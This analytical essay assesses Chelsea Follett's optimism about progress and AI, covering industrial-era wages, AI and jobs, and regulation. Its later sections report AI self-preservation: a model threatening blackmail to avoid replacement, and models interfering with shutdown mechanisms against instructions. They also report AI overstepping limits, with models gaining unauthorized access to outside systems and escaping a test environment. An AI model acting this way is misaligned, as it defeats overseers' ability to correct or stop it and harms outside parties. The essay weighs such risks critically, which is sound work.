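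Critics accuse Follett of encouraging complacency, worrying that people who hear how much life has improved will stop trying to help. Follett replied that progress is not inevitable, and that knowing how much has already changed can give people courage because it shows that hard problems can be solved. She hopes her descendants will live in a world as different from today's as today's is from the preindustrial one, and will pity people who had to live in the 2020s.

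That is a good reply to the charge that she encourages people to sit back. A reader who learns that half of all children once died might become more interested in saving the 4.9 million who still die each year. The reply is less effective against someone who worries that enthusiasm makes people careless. If the future depends on people's choices, it depends on their choices about safety too, and an engineer who works hard on a new technology because she believes in progress can still pay too little attention to what might go wrong with it.

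### The slow start of the Industrial Revolution

Ordinary people can wait decades to share in economic progress, as they did during the early Industrial Revolution. Allen calculated in *Engels' Pause* (2009) that British output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12 percent. He named the paper after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Those sixty years were longer than most working lives, so many people spent their careers in an economy that grew much faster than their pay.

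Life expectancy in Britain's large industrial towns fell for a time, to about 30 years in the 1830s, according to an estimate by Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney (1998). But Allen found that between 1840 and 1900 real wages rose by 123 percent, faster than output per worker, which rose by 90 percent. Workers who lived long enough, or their children, eventually gained a great deal.

Follett replies to part of this criticism in her essay by showing how bad life was before the factories. A *Grim Old Days* summary on the website of her project, Human Progress, makes the same point by quoting the historian Peter Laslett, who wrote that industry did not bring exploitation to England, because "It was there already." This is a strong answer to the claim that factories created poverty, but it doesn't explain why workers received so little of the new wealth for so long, or why town life became deadlier.

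The best reply is that wages might have done even worse without industry. England's population doubled between the 1780s and the 1840s, and Britain fought France for more than twenty years. In earlier centuries, population growth on that scale usually pushed wages down, so any rise was an achievement. Clark's wage figures also show larger gains than the ones Allen used. These points reduce the problem, but most historians still accept that workers' pay fell behind.

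An optimist about AI could also say that the delay should be shorter this time, because companies can adopt software much faster than they could build mills and railways. Faster adoption would bring the benefits sooner but give workers less time to adjust. British workers got their share partly through stronger unions, factory laws, cleaner water and the vote for most men, all of which they had by the end of the nineteenth century. Someone who expects AI to bring similar gains should expect to need some modern equivalent of these.

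### Is AI like earlier technologies?

Electricity is the most encouraging comparison. The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric power greatly raised productivity in American factories only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. Owners first had to replace factories designed around a central steam engine with ones where each machine had its own motor. The small economic effects of AI so far are compatible with a similar delay.

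O'Shaughnessy compared AI with a hammer and with fire, and said that the operator decides whether a tool does good or harm. His comparisons, and Follett's with rideshare companies, help explain why people resist new technology. They are less useful for predicting how AI will affect wages, because AI, unlike a hammer or a taxi app, may not need a worker.

Most earlier machines replaced muscle or a narrow mental skill such as arithmetic. People then moved into work that required broader judgment, and the machines often made that work more valuable. Bookkeepers who no longer had to add columns of figures could spend their time advising clients. If AI can exercise that judgment too, it may also be able to do the next job workers move to. A human expert takes decades to train, but a company that trains one excellent AI accountant can run thousands of copies of it.

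This could raise time prices even as money prices fell. Suppose AI cut the price of a good from $10 to $2, but competition from AI also cut a worker's wage from $20 an hour to $2. The good's time price would double, from half an hour of work to a full hour. Over the last two centuries wages rose because machines made workers more productive, so that history can't show what happens to wages when machines can do the work without them.

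One possible reply, from Pooley's essay, is that the only intelligence in artificial intelligence so far has been human. That reply was doubtful even in 2025, because a system that learned from people may still do their work without them. A better argument, from *Photons = Tokens*, is that someone must still decide which questions matter. But this protects human workers only as long as they are better than AI at deciding, and it would not provide work for everyone if a few people could direct many machines.

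Many people's preference for human service is a stronger reason to expect that people will keep some jobs. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* describes how Starbucks tried to run its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. Customers liked handwritten notes on their cups. Many people will probably still want a human nurse, teacher or priest, and if other goods became cheaper, they would have more money to pay for one. Nobody knows whether there would be enough of these jobs or how well they would pay.

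The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that human labor might go the way of horses, which did not find better jobs after the tractor arrived. But people, unlike horses, can own machines and vote. If AI did most of the work, people could still live better through cheaper goods, shares in the companies that own it, or public payments funded by taxes on those companies. Living standards could therefore still rise greatly, as Follett hopes, even if many people lost their wages, but that would depend on who owned the machines and how governments shared the gains. The free exchange she recommends would not by itself determine either.

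## How does she weigh AI's benefits against its dangers?

Follett has said more about why people fear AI than about whether that fear is justified. She told Jim O'Shaughnessy that anxiety about AI feeds nostalgia. She also said that resistance to the technology comes from people's bias against change and from incumbents, who fight "tooth and nail" against any innovation that threatens them, even if society as a whole would gain.

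Her example of an incumbent is the rideshare industry. Uber and Lyft began as outsiders and had to fight taxi companies and the regulations that protected them. Now that they are profitable, she said, they are trying to use regulation to keep out Waymo's self-driving cars. If those cars are as safe as the early evidence suggests, delaying them will lead to preventable deaths.

The example is more complicated than she made it sound. Since 2025, Uber has also offered rides in Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta, so it has a stake in the technology that threatens it. Most drivers can't protect themselves that way. Zimet notes that Senator Josh Hawley wants to ban self-driving cars to save the jobs of car and truck drivers. The word "incumbent" can cover older workers defending the only job they know as well as companies defending their profits.

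Self-interest also doesn't show who is right. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. A taxi company could lobby for a safety rule purely to hurt Waymo, and the rule might still save lives.

Some of the loudest warnings don't fit Follett's explanation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies building AI, and has repeatedly predicted "painful" white-collar job losses from it. Such warnings hardly come from nostalgia, though a cynic could say they advertise how powerful the product is.

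### Job losses

Follett accepts that "someone usually does stand to lose" from an innovation, but she doesn't say how many jobs AI might destroy or what anyone should do for the people who lose them.

Jay Richards of the conservative Heritage Foundation, a guest on her podcast, gave a fuller answer in a 2022 interview, which Human Progress' *Human Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* presents in abridged form. He argued that fear of mass unemployment rests on the lump of labor fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. When a machine makes something cheaper, customers have money left over to spend on other things, which somebody has to provide. Almost everyone in America lived and worked on farms at the country's founding, and fewer than 2 percent do now, but the rest found other work. Higgins (2026) made the same argument about farming in *Don't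 Panic*, written for the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank.

The farm example disproves the idea of a fixed amount of work, but it doesn't show that people will get the new jobs if AI can do those too. Richards replied that machines and humans are not relevantly alike, because software has no will or self-awareness. He said that a good enough tractor won't become an ox, but tractors replaced oxen anyway. An employer who wants the accounts checked cares whether the answer is correct, and a program doesn't need to be conscious to get it right.

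The evidence so far favors Richards on total employment. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The AI 'job apocalypse' that never came* cites Yale Budget Lab researchers who found no discernible disruption across the American economy 33 months after ChatGPT's release.

The evidence is less encouraging for young people in exposed occupations. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied payroll records of millions of American workers. Employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs, while employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The Inquirer's columnist also reported a sharp drop in entry-level hiring of programmers. Higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of this.

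Both findings can be true, because young programmers are too small a group to noticeably affect the national figures. Both also cover a period before today's coding agents, so neither is a good guide to what happens next.

Richards predicted some of this. He told Follett that AI might well take over part of what coders do, while interpersonal skills would become more valuable. He worried most about speed. The move off the farm took generations, so many families could leave when the children grew up and chose other work, but the industry that made and repaired 8-track tapes disappeared well within one working life. Richards said it could be true to tell someone who has just lost a job and can't pay the mortgage that there will be more jobs in two years, but "It still doesn't solve the problem."

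He opposed a universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, because he thought it would pay people not to work. He recommended a broad education instead. That is sensible advice for a teenager, but it is little help to someone laid off at fifty. Creative destruction is easier to defend when the winners compensate the losers, and Follett has not proposed a way to do that.

### Old panics and failed predictions

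Follett often places fear of AI in a long line of mistaken fears. In a 2024 Human Progress interview, *Digital Technology and the Regulatory State*, she told Jennifer Huddleston, a technology policy specialist at Cato, that people had feared radio would rot young people's brains, cars would kill romance and bicycles would destabilize society. She added that new technologies do sometimes bring real challenges. Schlott's *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026) also offers Cato's readers history as a guide to their fears. In a Harvard law journal, Dickinson describes a recurring pattern of wonder, fear and then legislation, and argues that the resulting laws entrench incumbents and suppress experiments.

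A list of silly panics leaves out the warnings that proved right. Fears that cars would kill romance were wrong, but cars did kill pedestrians, as other people had feared. American road deaths per mile driven have fallen by about 95 percent since the early 1920s, thanks to better roads, vehicles and medicine, and to rules on licensing, seat belts and drunk driving. Doctors warned about leaded gasoline in the 1920s, but governments took about fifty years to act.

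O'Shaughnessy brought up the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrongly predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Ehrlich also lost a bet with the economist Julian Simon, who expected five metals to become cheaper between 1980 and 1990. Follett criticized Ehrlich for citing his scientific awards instead of changing his mind. She compared him with people who had said that climate change would make the world uninhabitable in twelve years, and suggested that humans may be prone to predicting doom.

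A forecaster's poor record is a good reason to trust them less, and even to be more skeptical of similar forecasts by other people, but it can't show that a particular mechanism won't work. Follett's best argument against Ehrlich addressed the two mechanisms where his reasoning failed. She explained that parents had fewer children once they could expect them to survive, and that the new crop varieties and better farming methods of the Green Revolution raised harvests enormously. An equally good reply on AI would identify the step that fails in the argument about misalignment, for example by showing that developers can reliably tell what aims a system has acquired.

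Predictions can also fail because people act on them. Norman Borlaug bred the high-yielding wheat behind much of the Green Revolution, and he and the foundations that paid for his work were trying to prevent hunger. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so survivors will always find that every past forecast of it was wrong, whether the danger was tiny or they were lucky.

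### Has she answered the problem of misalignment?

Follett does not appear to have weighed AI's benefits against its dangers directly. She came closest in her conversation with Huddleston. According to the transcript on Human Progress, she opened by mentioning "the idea that AI will go rogue and actually destroy the world", said that the benefits of technology were relatively under-discussed, and asked about them. She later raised other fears, including monopolies, online misinformation, children's safety and data privacy, but did not return to rogue AI. Huddleston brought up "doomsday terminator" fears herself and answered that people already use AI in maps, search and email. That is true, but the harmlessness of a map app is weak evidence that a system that can act on its own would be safe.

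Will Duffield took the problem more seriously in his interview with Follett around the end of 2022, the full transcript of which is on Human Progress. He used his paperclip example to show that even an AI trying to follow orders would need limits on how it carried them out. He also asked whose aims an AI should share, since people's interests conflict. He thought misuse was a real danger too. Most people who become terrorists "just aren't very bright", he said, and a helpful AI could show them how to build a bomb they couldn't have built alone.

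Duffield still wanted ordinary people to have access. He argued that if only vetted or powerful users could have advanced AI, existing gaps in wealth and power would widen, and governments would be more likely to steer the technology toward military uses. He thought it was too early for much regulation, because people would discover the misuses by using the tools. He wanted the law to hold the user responsible for any harm, as it does when someone prints illegal images.

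This was a reasonable position on the chatbots of 2022, but its parts conflict as AI becomes more capable. If access to AI is broad enough to protect citizens from a powerful government, the terrorists Duffield described will have it too. Blaming the user works when the user meant to cause harm, but in a case of misalignment nobody meant to.

Follett's questions only hint at her own view. She asked Duffield whether there had been any premature attempts at regulation, adding, "Or is that fortunately not yet?" The word "fortunately" suggests that she agreed with him about the timing of regulation, though she then said that ChatGPT had supplied the ideas for most of her questions.

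### Her colleagues on AI fears

HumanProgress.org published direct answers in 2026, by other writers. The most careful one is the philosopher Maarten Boudry's *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't*. It attacks instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal will try to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help it reach the goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summed up this idea by saying that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead.

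Boudry thinks this projects human instincts onto machines. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but a chess program doesn't resist when someone switches it off one move before checkmate. Designers can make an AI's goals conditional, so that it pursues them only while running and always accepts new instructions. In one well-known test, Anthropic's model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Boudry calls this role-play in a contrived story full of hints pointing to blackmail.

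A reader of the newsletter then cited a paper in which some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism up to 97 percent of the time, despite explicit instructions not to. The reply on Human Progress was that the same models comply when the wording changes, so they have no stable drive to survive. That is a good argument against the idea that the models secretly want to live, but it is less reassuring about safety, because an AI that is only playing a part can still break into a computer.

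Boudry accepts much of this. He calls current agents a "hot mess", advises against giving them unrestricted access to email and bank accounts, and thinks governments should probably ban AI systems that copy themselves. His claim that designers can keep goals conditional is less well supported. Developers train a modern AI rather than writing its goals into it line by line, so they have to infer what it has learned by testing how it behaves, and they can be wrong.

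Zimet's essay is about the benefits and dangers of technology as a whole. He discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white and helpful, but a black one would destroy the civilization that drew it. Zimet prefers the physicist David Deutsch's reply that each white ball reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge also protects people. However, the order of the draws matters, because a defense against a dangerous AI helps only if it arrives before the AI does.

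Zimet also says that stagnation would be more certain to kill humanity than invention, since asteroids and other natural threats will come eventually. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) estimated from humanity's long survival that the chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year. Such a risk is a good reason to keep developing technology over the centuries, but it gives little reason to hurry in any particular decade.

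The two essays are also hard to reconcile. Zimet suggests that a general intelligence should be able to discover moral truths, if there are any. Boudry insists that intelligence doesn't determine what anyone wants. If Boudry is right, a very intelligent AI could understand morality perfectly and still ignore it.

### What outside testers found

AI systems have already done things nobody intended, which shows that an AI can cause trouble without any wish to survive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real computer systems. Testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July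 2026 and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. None of these incidents was close to a catastrophe, and human mistakes contributed to Anthropic's cases.

The best outside judgment of the larger danger comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment as of July 2026. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

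Their review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one of its limitations that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

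These reviews support Follett against anyone who says that current models are about to kill everyone. They give much less support to her hopes for the future, because the dramatic gains she expects depend on more capable AI, and METR called the risk low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

### What would a year's delay cost?

Follett has not put numbers on the choice between faster progress and lower risk. The following calculation is only an illustration, and it is not hers. Suppose that a rule delays AI's benefits by one year but reduces the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive. The rule breaks even, counting only present lives, when

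reduction in risk = lives lost through delay ÷ 8 billion.

If the delay results in 30,000 deaths, roughly three-quarters of the number on American roads each year, the rule must cut the risk by about 1 in 267,000. If a year's delay results in 20 million deaths that AI would have prevented, about a third of all deaths in the world each year, the rule must cut the risk by 1 in 400, for example from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.

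The second case shows that great optimism about AI can make delay hard to justify. Someone who thinks the total risk is below 1 in 400 should reject the year's delay, because a rule can't remove more risk than there is. A shorter delay is easier to justify: if the losses from delay grow evenly over the year, a month of testing would break even if it removed a 1 in 4,800 risk.

The calculation assumes that the rule postpones every benefit by exactly a year, that each death counts equally and that delay makes AI safer. But delay could make AI more dangerous if careful companies stopped while careless ones carried on. The calculation also leaves out smaller disasters, the value of better health and higher incomes, and everyone not yet born. Counting future generations would usually strengthen the case for caution, because extinction would prevent all their lives, while a year's delay would postpone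 some of their gains.

### Overregulation and safety rules

Follett's case against overregulation begins with economic freedom. She told O'Shaughnessy that people with good ideas can improve other people's lives when they can trade freely and regulators don't hold them back. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced a moratorium on new AI data centers until the country has strong national safeguards. The proposal, which Zimet discusses, clearly conflicts with Follett's wish for more data centers.

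The best argument on her side is that the victims of a bad rule are hard to see. Parents can testify before Congress if a chatbot harms their teenager, but nobody will know if a ban stops a chatbot from helping one. Adam Omary and Jennifer Huddleston (2026) made this argument in *What If AI Chatbots Are Saving Lives?*, an essay against a bill that would bar minors from using companion chatbots. They cite a survey of over 1,000 adolescents and young adults in which 13 percent had used a chatbot for help with their mental health, and more than nine in ten of those users said it had helped. They also mention research on about 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said, without being asked, that it had kept them from killing themselves.

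Those reports are a good reason to study the question before passing a ban, but they don't prove that chatbots save lives overall. People harmed by a chatbot may be less likely to answer a survey, and some can't answer at all. Omary and Huddleston acknowledge that nobody knows how many lives the technology has saved.

The case for safety rules is strongest when people couldn't repair the harm afterward. In a free market, businesses learn from mistakes. A bad restaurant loses its customers, and a company that sells a faulty heater pays damages and redesigns it. That process fails if the first serious mistake kills the customers, the company's staff and the judges. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that spends six months on safety tests may lose business to one that doesn't.

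Follett's principles support some rules on AI. She defends "free and voluntary exchange", but a company that releases a dangerous AI also endangers people who never agreed to buy it. Stopping one person from imposing a deadly risk on another is one of the few jobs most libertarians would give to government.

Her warning about incumbents is still a good guide to writing such rules. Requiring every start-up to have a license would favor the largest AI companies, which could afford lawyers that their future competitors could not. A narrower law could require only the developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents and admit independent testers, without letting the developers veto what the testers publish. Such a law would not restrict driverless cars or robot housekeepers, and would give the public better evidence about whether stricter rules were worthwhile.
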